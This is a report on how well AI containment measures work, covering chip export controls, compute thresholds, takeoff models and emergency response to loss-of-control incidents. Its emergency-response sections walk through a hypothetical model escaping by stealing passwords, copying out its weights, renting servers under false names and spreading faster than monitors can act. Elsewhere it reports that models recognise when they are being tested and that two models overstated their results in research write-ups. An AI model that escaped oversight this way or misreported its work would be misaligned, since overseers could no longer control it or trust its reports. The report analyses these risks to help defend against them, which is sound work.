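# How well AI containment measures work: controls on computing power and emergency response plans

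## What containment measures are and what it would mean for them to work

Containment measures are steps that governments and companies take to limit the harm an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. There are two kinds. Controls on computing power act before anything has gone wrong, by limiting who can obtain the specialised chips that advanced AI needs or what the owners of those chips can do with them. American restrictions on selling such chips to China are the best-known example. Emergency response begins when someone notices that a system is doing something dangerous. People then try to shut it down, cut its connections or regain control of it in some other way.

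It is hard to say whether either family of measures works, partly because "works" can mean several things. A chip ban that delays a rival by a year succeeds if the aim was a year's delay, but not if the aim was to keep the rival from ever building the system.

### Chips and what they are for

An AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training is the process of finding those numbers. Software runs examples through the model, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question or to run an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. Running one copy takes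 far less computing power than training did, though the amount has risen with models that reason at length before they answer.

People in the field call computing power "compute". They measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, each of which is one FLOP. They add up chips of different kinds in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

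*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four features that make compute convenient to control. Large-scale training takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can keep them from a buyer. Officials can also count them. Finally, a handful of companies dominate key steps in making chips, so governments have only a few points in the supply chain to regulate. A compute control is any rule or device that exploits these features, such as an export ban or an on-chip mechanism (hardware or firmware that reports or restricts how a chip is used). Location verification, which checks where a chip is after its sale, addresses diversion, the movement of legally sold chips to a buyer or country not allowed to have them.

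A finished model is much harder to withhold. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. A developer short of chips can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A limit on chips therefore restricts someone who wants to train a leading model from scratch much more than someone who wants to run a few copies of an existing model.

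### Loss of control

Planners in this field worry most about loss of control, but they define it differently. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, define it as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Bengio and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a situation in which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

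The difference affects how successful emergency responses appear. Suppose an AI agent copies itself to a rented server, and its developer finds and deletes the copy within the hour. Under RAND's wording, that could count as a loss of control that an emergency response ended. Under the International AI Safety Report's wording, no loss of control took place, because regaining control was easy. Anyone who counts only the cases that were extremely costly or impossible to reverse will find a poor record for emergency response, because that definition excludes the easy successes, so RAND's wording is better for judging whether responses work.

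Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) replaces the single threshold with a scale based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" covers minor harm. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction, which would leave nobody to respond. Emergency measures are therefore mainly useful for containing bounded loss of control and preventing it from becoming strict.

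In emergency planning, a playbook is a plan written in advance that sets out who does what and in which order. It may rely on a kill switch, which is a maintained technical ability to stop a model, a chip or a facility on command. Stopping the system may not be enough. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment in a narrow sense, which stops the incident by cutting off the system's access to computers, networks or power, from "threat neutralization", which removes the system before they are restored. If dormant copies survive on machines that nobody checked, restoring the network restarts the emergency.

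Both kinds of measure may also have to work during a takeoff, a period in which AI capabilities rise very fast, usually because AI does much of the research that improves AI. Bengio and colleagues consider a dramatic acceleration before 2030 plausible, but also a plateau or a continuation of the current pace. In a takeoff, plans and thresholds would go out of date quickly, and people would have less time for each step of a response.

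### Compared with what?

A containment measure is effective to the extent that it makes things turn out better than they would have without it. Most of the difficulty is in estimating what would have happened without it, because the observed outcome alone doesn't show how much difference the measure made. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country under export controls ends up with a million H100-equivalents. The controls cut its supply by two thirds if it would otherwise have bought three million, but had almost no effect if a shortage of electricity would have limited it to 1.1 million anyway.

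The British government's guidance on evaluation, *Quality in policy impact evaluation*, puts two common research designs among the weaker and riskier ones. One compares what happened with a forecast of what would have happened without the policy. The other uses data only from the group under the policy, often from before and after it starts. Studies of chip controls mostly have to use these designs, because there is no country similar to China that the United States left free of controls. A long run of data from before and after helps, but AI changes so fast that the old trend is a poor guide to what would have come next. The comparison also has to account for substitutes, since a buyer who cannot import chips may rent them abroad, use worse domestic ones or distil someone else's model.

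It is also hard to tell whether emergency measures work. An agent that stops after a shutdown order might have crashed by itself. A year without incidents may mean that the safeguards are good or that nothing tested them. Apollo Research argues that nobody can infer safety from an absence of incidents, and that assurance would have to come beforehand.

It also helps to be clear about which result a measure aims at:

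- **Prevention** means that the harmful event never happens. The natural measure is a change in probability.
- **Delay** means that it happens later. The measure is time, and the value depends entirely on what people do with that time.
- **Detection** means that someone finds out early enough to act. A location check that reveals a smuggled chip has not yet stopped anything.
- **Recovery** means that people regain control and repair the damage. Time and cost are the measures.

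A measure can help in one respect and do harm in another. An export ban might delay a rival's project but lead the rival to buy in secret, which makes detection harder. Cutting the power to a region might stop a rogue system but damage hospitals and food supplies so badly that they take years to recover.

### A chain of probabilities

A control stops a dangerous activity only if the control covers that activity, someone detects it, someone with authority acts on the finding, and the action succeeds. The chance of all four is a product:

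P(stopped) = P(covered) × P(detected, if covered) × P(acted on, if detected) × P(stopped, if acted on)

In a hypothetical example, a rule covers 90 per cent of dangerous projects, inspectors notice 80 per cent of those, officials act on 70 per cent of what the inspectors notice, and 80 per cent of the actions succeed. Although each step works at least 70 per cent of the time, the control stops only about 40 per cent of dangerous projects (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8). Extending the rule to cover every project would raise that share only to 45 per cent, while getting officials to act on 90 per cent of findings would raise it to 52 per cent. If all four steps were equally reliable, each would have to succeed about 97 per cent of the time to stop nine projects in ten.

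Nuclear security has used this kind of calculation for decades. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Matter, 2007), part of a training course for people who guard nuclear sites, defines a system's effectiveness as the probability that guards interrupt intruders, multiplied by the probability that the guards overcome the intruders once they have interrupted them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) splits detection into the chance that a sensor detects something and the chance that somebody correctly works out the cause of the alarm. This split also suits AI, where a log may record strange behaviour that no one interprets correctly.

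The figures can safely be multiplied only if each is conditional on the steps before it. Matter tells students to take both nuclear probabilities from the same scenario. A detection rate measured on careless smugglers is a poor guide to the rate for a state intelligence service, which is also more likely to find a gap in coverage and to resist whatever action follows. Because an adversary can also choose a route, nuclear analysts rate a site by its most vulnerable path. If a control would stop 70 per cent of attempts by one route and 10 per cent by another, a well-informed adversary would take the second and have a 10 per cent chance of being stopped.

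That rule is probably too strict for chips and about right for escaped models. Training a leading model takes a great many chips, so a control that stops 40 per cent of smuggled shipments still reduces the supply, and one shipment getting through is not a disaster. But one surviving copy of a dangerous model may be enough to cause one. If each escape attempt has an independent 40 per cent chance of being stopped, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is about 94 per cent.

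### A race against spread

The chain leaves out time. In an emergency, detecting the problem, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision must together take less time than the system needs to get beyond reach, for example by copying itself onto so many machines that nobody can find all the copies. Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window", in which a system has just become independent of its operators but still depends on computers that they can identify. Somani and colleagues write that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

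The nuclear method combines the race and the chain. An alarm counts only if the intruder still needs more time than the guards do, and Matter calls the last sensor that meets this condition the critical detection point. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model needs twelve hours to get beyond reach: two to obtain passwords, three to copy out its weights, four to rent servers under false names and three to spread. Monitors have an independent 30 per cent chance of raising the alarm at the start of each stage. If the operators need five hours to decide and act, an alarm at any stage before the spreading comes in time, and the chance of at least one such alarm is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. With the same monitors, the chance drops to 51 per cent if the operators need eight hours, because an alarm at the server-renting stage then comes too late, and to 30 per cent if they need eleven.

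Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, supply some less hypothetical numbers. The Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours in July 2001. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, modelled worms of this type with an equation from epidemiology:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here i is the infected share of vulnerable machines and β is the rate at which an infected machine reaches vulnerable ones. Growth is exponential early on. If there are 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine tries ten random addresses a second, β is about 3 per hour. The number of infections then doubles roughly every 14 minutes, and a one-hour delay in responding lets it grow about twentyfold.

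Containment depends almost as much on what defenders can recognise as on how fast they react. According to *Reaction times*, a slide from the internet research centre CAIDA, defenders who block infected machines one by one must react within 25 minutes to hold a worm with that probing rate to 10 per cent of vulnerable machines after a day. Defenders who filter out the worm's own code have three hours, because one description of the code covers every copy. CAIDA considered 24 hours a reasonable estimate for a wide-scale human response, so automatic defences would have to contain the worm until then. Moore and colleagues concluded that containment must start automatically within minutes and cover nearly all internet paths. They also designed for worse-than-average outbreaks. The average simulated worm had infected 55 per cent of vulnerable machines after four hours, but a defender who wanted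 95 per cent confidence had to plan for 80 per cent.

The comparison with AI is loose. A worm is a small program that runs on any vulnerable machine, whereas a leading model has very large weights and needs powerful chips, so it should spread more slowly and there should be fewer places to look for it. But unlike Code-Red, a capable model could change its behaviour in reaction to the response.

It is also unclear how fast an AI incident would unfold. Gruetzemacher thinks some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* holds that loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, which would leave time for early detection to help. A slow case is easier to catch in principle, but there may never be a moment when anyone feels entitled to shut the system down. In a fast case, the obvious remedy is an automatic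 cut-off, like those that halt trading when a stock market plunges, because it doesn't wait for a human decision. Gruetzemacher favours these for accidents but considers them generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure, where a false alarm would be ruinous, so the most drastic measures would still have to wait for people to deliberate.

### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody has yet had to contain an AI system that was causing a catastrophe. Smaller incidents, such as the one in July 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, test only some of the steps in containment. Experiments are limited too. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of properties that could lead to loss of control, such as deception and self-replication. They judged loss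 of control "weakly plausible", which grades the evidence and is not a probability. The models studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the grade describes systems well behind today's. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold outside the laboratory, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible research can never provide such grounds for the most dangerous properties. Containment research has the same limit, because no responsible researcher would release a dangerous system to find out whether anyone could catch it. Even a safe drill with a live model may mislead, since models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues report.

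Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for better evidence can leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Until better evidence is available, the case for or against any containment measure has to rest on indirect evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Typical weakness |
|---|---|
| Theory and models of AI progress | The answer follows from assumptions that nobody has been able to check |
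| The record of chip export controls | There is no comparison case, and smugglers hide the data |
| Engineering tests of chips and tracking | A working prototype may not survive a determined attacker or mass production |
| Design studies for treaties | They assume that states would sign and cooperate |
| Expert plans | They rest on judgement, and few people have tried to carry them out |
| Legal analysis | Having the power to give an order does not mean using it in time |
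| Feasibility studies of shutdowns | Nobody can rehearse the largest measures at full scale |
| Exercises | The players know it is a drill, and the organisers wrote the scenario |
| Real incidents | They are few and mild, and the public hears only of those that someone detected |

Other fields also rely on evidence of this quality. The IAEA recommends models, simulations and expert judgement where direct testing is impossible, and it advises evaluators to combine methods because each has its own weaknesses. It also warns that a checklist can establish compliance with the rules but is a limited guide to effectiveness, so a company or ministry's report that it has an emergency plan is limited evidence that the plan would work. *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations* (Jackson, Faith and Willis, 2010), a RAND study, used methods from reliability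 engineering to judge how a response would perform in a future disaster. Its data on past performance came from reports written after real incidents, and few such reports exist for AI.

The kinds of evidence also cover different parts of the chain. Engineering tests mostly concern detection, legal analysis and exercises concern the decision to act, and feasibility studies concern whether the action would succeed. Multiplying one figure from each could give a result that is much too high or much too low, because a detection rate from a laboratory and a decision rate from a tabletop exercise come from different scenarios.

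## Theory on whether limiting compute would limit AI and slow a takeoff

Every compute control rests on the assumption that someone who cannot get enough chips cannot build a leading AI system. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and seventeen co-authors gave the first full version of the argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. AI has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the only one a government can realistically withhold, because it comes from physical machines, while data and algorithms are information that people can copy at almost no cost.

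The argument depends on the four premises about chips already described (they can be detected, withheld and counted, and their supply chain is concentrated) and on a fifth, that the most capable AI systems need a great many chips. Critics have found problems with all five, but the fifth gets weaker every year.

### The premises about chips

A large training run is easy to detect when it fills one enormous data centre. Developers could avoid detection through distributed training, which splits a run across many small sites that exchange results over the internet. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* raised this problem soon after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists some possible responses: governments could limit the memory of unmonitored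 clusters, lower the size at which monitoring starts, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or have intelligence agencies search for hidden training runs. All of these are more expensive or more intrusive than monitoring a few large buildings. However, splitting a run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, so the developer still has to get them from someone.

Exclusion looks feasible because so few countries have many chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI that give the United States about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold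 a year. If the total stock grows at the same rate, chips made after a control begins will account for 60 per cent of all AI computing power after one year and 84 per cent after two. Barnett warns that the older, untracked chips could still be enough for a large secret training run, and smuggling adds to the untracked supply.

The chip supply chain looks likely to stay concentrated for some years. A handful of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a few suppliers of memory and of lithography machines, which print the circuits. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. The main threat to this concentration is the controls themselves, because a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to build its own supply chain. Sastry, Heim and their co-authors list this among the risks.

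Officials can count chips and operations, but they also have to decide which operations belong to a model. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that existing rules define FLOP so loosely that developers can easily exploit loopholes. One example is distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that people usually count only the operations spent on the small model. The small model then appears to have taken far less compute than it did.

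### The premise about AI

According to Bengio and colleagues, the compute used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Developers would be unlikely to have paid for this growth if it did not improve their models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute as a guide to risk, arguing that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. At least one model, GPT-5, is a clear exception. According to a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained it with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model.

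Hooker's main evidence against the premise is that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of the parameters. Hooker also plotted two years of entries on a public leaderboard and found more and more large models that scored below the best small one. These comparisons are weaker than they look because the small winners are mostly newer, which mixes the effect of size with that of date. Parameter count also doesn't measure compute, since a developer can use a lot of compute to train a small model on a lot of data. Hooker does show that a given amount of compute yields more capability each year.

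Training compute also doesn't measure what people do with a model after training. Reasoning models give better answers when they use more inference compute, with no extra training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this as one way that thresholds become less effective, along with the reuse of existing models and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original training. Gomes cites an experiment in which training on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, compromised a model's safeguards.

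Barnett replies that a model might need a large cluster for inference to reason its way to dangerous capabilities, in which case people monitoring large data centres would notice the activity. This reply gets weaker as inference gets cheaper, and Gomes reports estimates that the price of a given level of performance has been falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

Sastry, Heim and their co-authors concede that some specialised models, such as military ones, could pose major risks with little compute, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing from controls. The premise that limiting compute would limit AI therefore holds best for developers trying to build the world's most capable general-purpose model at a given time. It hardly holds for running an existing model, which Barnett says takes only a few chips, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for training a leading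 one.

### Thresholds that stand still

Governments have mostly used compute to decide which models to scrutinize, rather than to ban any. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Hooker objects that none of these policies justified its threshold.

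One problem with a fixed compute threshold is that it covers more models each year as training budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 would exceed 10^26. Another problem is that developers can train more capable models over time without exceeding the threshold. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls tenfold a year, then after one year a developer could train a model with that capability without exceeding 10^25 FLOP. If the requirement falls threefold a year, this would take a little over two years.

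The two problems call for opposite remedies, since an overworked regulator would want to raise the threshold and someone worried about a particular capability would have to lower it. Hooker proposes automatically setting the threshold at a percentile of each year's models and combining it with an index of several risk measures. The percentile would keep the workload steady, but the threshold would rise with the leading models while the compute needed for any particular dangerous capability fell. The index would then have to catch dangerous models below the threshold.

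*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Heim and Leonie Koessler, defends thresholds as one tool among many, which capability tests should supplement. This defense works well for regulation, where a first filter that is easy to apply can make a fair number of mistakes and still be useful, but it works less well for a cap meant to stop anyone from creating a dangerous model, since nobody can test a model's capabilities before it is trained.

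### How much time a cap buys

Suppose that a capability takes C₀ operations of training today and that better algorithms and data halve the requirement every h months. After t months it is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

If a cap holds developers to 1/k of today's requirement, they reach the capability when C(t) has fallen to C₀/k. Solving for t gives the delay:

delay = h × log₂(k)

If compute is capped at one eighth of the requirement, the requirement must halve three times before it fits under the cap. If each halving takes 8 months, the delay is 24 months, and if each takes 2 months, the delay is only 6. Tightening the cap from one eighth to one sixteenth adds only one more halving, while slowing research so that each halving takes twice as long would double the delay. This is why Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some AI research as well if they wanted to hold back progress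 for more than a few months.

The formula also applies to a freeze on compute. Suppose training compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year and a capability is two years away. After those two years, a developer with frozen compute has one twenty-fifth of what it would have had, so it needs another 4.6 halvings. These take 17 months if h is 3.6 and 37 months if h is 8.

Nobody knows h, the halving time, precisely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of between 6 and 8 months, one of them from Epoch AI's earlier work. The newest overall estimate for training is Ho's, from February 2026. Ho's best guess was that the compute requirement falls tenfold a year, which means it halves every 3.6 months. The 80 per cent interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold, so h could be anywhere from 2 to 12 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli,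 October 2026) uses a figure equivalent to a halving every 9 months, but that figure mainly describes the compute needed to run a model.

The lowest and highest estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls are even further apart. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a fall of about 1.6-fold a year when model size and data stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, it fitted a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median line gives a 16-fold fall each year, and a subjectively weighted average gives 60-fold.

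| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | h (months) | Delay from a cap at one eighth (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 18 | 53 |
| Epoch AI's 2024 study, early stage of training only | 3-fold | 7.6 | 23 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess, February 2026 | 10-fold | 3.6 | 11 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 2.9 | 9 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 2 | 6 |

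The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figures describe catch-up, or how little compute a developer needs to match what another has already done. A follower can distil the leader's model or copy its methods, so catch-up is the right measure for an export ban on one country while others keep advancing. The figures probably overstate how fast progress would be under a cap that binds everyone, because there would be no leader to copy.

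Ho also has doubts because some improvements help only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared older and newer model designs in small experiments. The switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounted for 72 per cent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 compute levels. In the experiments, it cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. At small scales, a decade of algorithmic progress might have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for leading models.

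If that pattern holds, a tight cap slows AI development more than the formula implies, because it keeps developers at the scale where better algorithms help least. Barnett worries that a single consumer chip could one day train a dangerous model. Suppose such a chip performs 10^14 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year. If training a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations today and that number falls tenfold each year, the chip could do it with a year of running time in about four and a half years. The pattern suggests that it would take longer, perhaps much longer, to reach that point. But the study's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and it extends the result to 10^23, which is a big leap.

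*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the extreme case with a simple equation, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T frozen, capability can never exceed T², however good the algorithms get. The paper also offers an explanation of the evidence that is less encouraging for compute caps. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they were scaling up, in which case a cap would prompt them to look for algorithms that suit small scale.

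A cap may also slow the discovery of better algorithms, because researchers need chips for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that experiments are the only input that matters. In its model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute, so halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves that of algorithmic efficiency too. Under a complete freeze, algorithmic progress would keep slowing and h would lengthen over time.

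They applied this to OpenAI's own spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They measured progress by time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that an AI completes at a given success rate. In their projection, AI succeeds at month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and reaches an 80 per cent success rate seven years later than it otherwise would. These dates are already doubtful because they extend a trend in which horizons doubled every seven months, whereas Tadepalli cites a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. The link between training compute and time horizon held up fairly well in the two families of models they checked, but that check does not test whether algorithmic progress depends on experiments, which their conclusion about delays assumes.

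### Whether a takeoff needs more chips

All of this assumes that people do the research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than any human could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". The modern version of this idea is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without more chips or human researchers. If that can happen, freezing the supply of chips would not prevent a takeoff.

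Tom Davidson built an early formal model of a takeoff in a 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, Daniel Eth and Davidson narrowed the question by starting from the point when AI has fully automated AI research. More efficient software then lets the same chips run more automated researchers, which make the software more efficient again. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which counteracts this feedback.

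Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of total research takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each takes 15 per cent more time and the explosion dies out. The published estimates Tadepalli collects don't settle whether r is above or below 1. Eth and Davidson put it between 1 and 4, Davidson and Thomas Houlden put it at 1.2 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and a study of computer chess found 0.83.

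Sceptics reply that researchers also need chips for experiments, and that a million automated researchers with nothing to run them on would achieve little. How much force this has depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, written σ, which measures how easily one can stand in for the other. The usual formula for research effort F, with compute K and labour L, is

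F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight on compute. Suppose that the weights are equal and that AI multiplies research labour a hundredfold while the chips stay the same. Research effort grows about 35-fold if σ is 2.58 and tenfold if σ is 1. It doesn't quite double if σ is 0.5, and it doesn't grow at all if σ is 0.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, the two are good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58. A second version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Such experiments became more expensive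 relative to wages because the largest models grew so fast. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

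The data are not enough to choose between the two estimates. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate with a very different ratio, in which OpenAI used 90 per cent of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs.

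The disagreement is over whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu mention the optimistic view that researchers can use extra labour to design better experiments and choose which ones to run at large scale. Ho cites an OpenAI researcher's experience that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Ho thinks better training data might get round the compute bottleneck, but leans towards expecting the bottleneck to be strong.

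Tadepalli divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work each chip does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, which adds no researchers. An explosion requires a return above 1 on both. The central estimates were 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulated draws.

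Tadepalli says that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for training and for experiments. Those shortages are two of the main ways a chip control would be expected to work, so we cannot infer from the result whether such a control would stop a takeoff.

Whatever the value of σ, the number of chips in Whitfill and Wu's equations affects how long an explosion takes, but not whether it happens. Once AI does practically all the research, cutting every kind of research compute to an eighth also cuts research effort to an eighth. Each stage then takes 8^λ times as long, where λ measures how well research can proceed in parallel. A takeoff that would have lasted six months lasts four years if λ is 1 and about 17 months if λ is 0.5. So a cut in chips could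 delay progress more during a takeoff than before one, but only if it covers the chips that run the automated researchers, which a limit on training runs alone would not.

It is also unclear how well research can proceed in parallel. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that the difficulty of dividing up and recombining the work of millions of virtual researchers could delay an explosion. If so, takeoff would be slower anyway, and cutting the supply of chips would affect its speed less.

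### Signs from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues examined whether AI progress had already begun to accelerate in a self-sustaining way. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and calculated that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for the acceleration to sustain itself. Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9 per cent a point, and probably an overestimate, so the researchers concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough, though it was getting stronger.

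The conclusion is fragile because the 15 per cent threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If it grows tenfold, as Ho guesses, and nothing else changes, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent and the same evidence points to an acceleration. But research inputs have probably also grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

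Companies' own reports are mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an article on the news site Decrypt. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment. That explanation fits the view that chips still limit progress. In an interview published on 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both statements could be true, since AI may contribute a lot to each new model without speeding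 up progress. Neither statement came with the data outsiders would need to check it.

In a more direct test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. The test suggests that AI was still weak at inventing methods, an ability assumed in models of full automation. However, it covers a single problem and provides little evidence about the many smaller improvements that are also part of AI research.

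A more basic problem with using any of these models to judge a chip control is that researchers fitted them to years when people did nearly all the research and chips, staff and budgets all grew several-fold a year. When all the inputs grow together, it is very hard to tell which caused the progress. Nobody has observed a leading company working with a fixed stock of chips, let alone one with automated researchers. The models also mostly assume that quantities such as σ and r stay constant, but these might change during a takeoff.

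An experiment would be more informative than another model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare the results, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

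## The record of chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China because American officials feared that the chips would strengthen China's military and erode the American lead in AI. The restrictions are the largest real trial of a compute control so far. They were not designed to contain a dangerous AI system, but they do test whether a government can keep chips away from a buyer with plenty of money and good reasons to cheat, which containment would also require.

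### The rules and their reversals

The earliest controls, from 2019, covered chipmaking equipment and particular companies such as Huawei, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In October 2022 the Commerce Department added all chips above certain performance limits, and a year later it tightened those limits. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, that stayed within them. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal in computing power to about 220,000 H100s, before the department restricted the H20 too in April 2025. Three months later the Trump administration let sales resume, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. China itself then restricted H20 imports.

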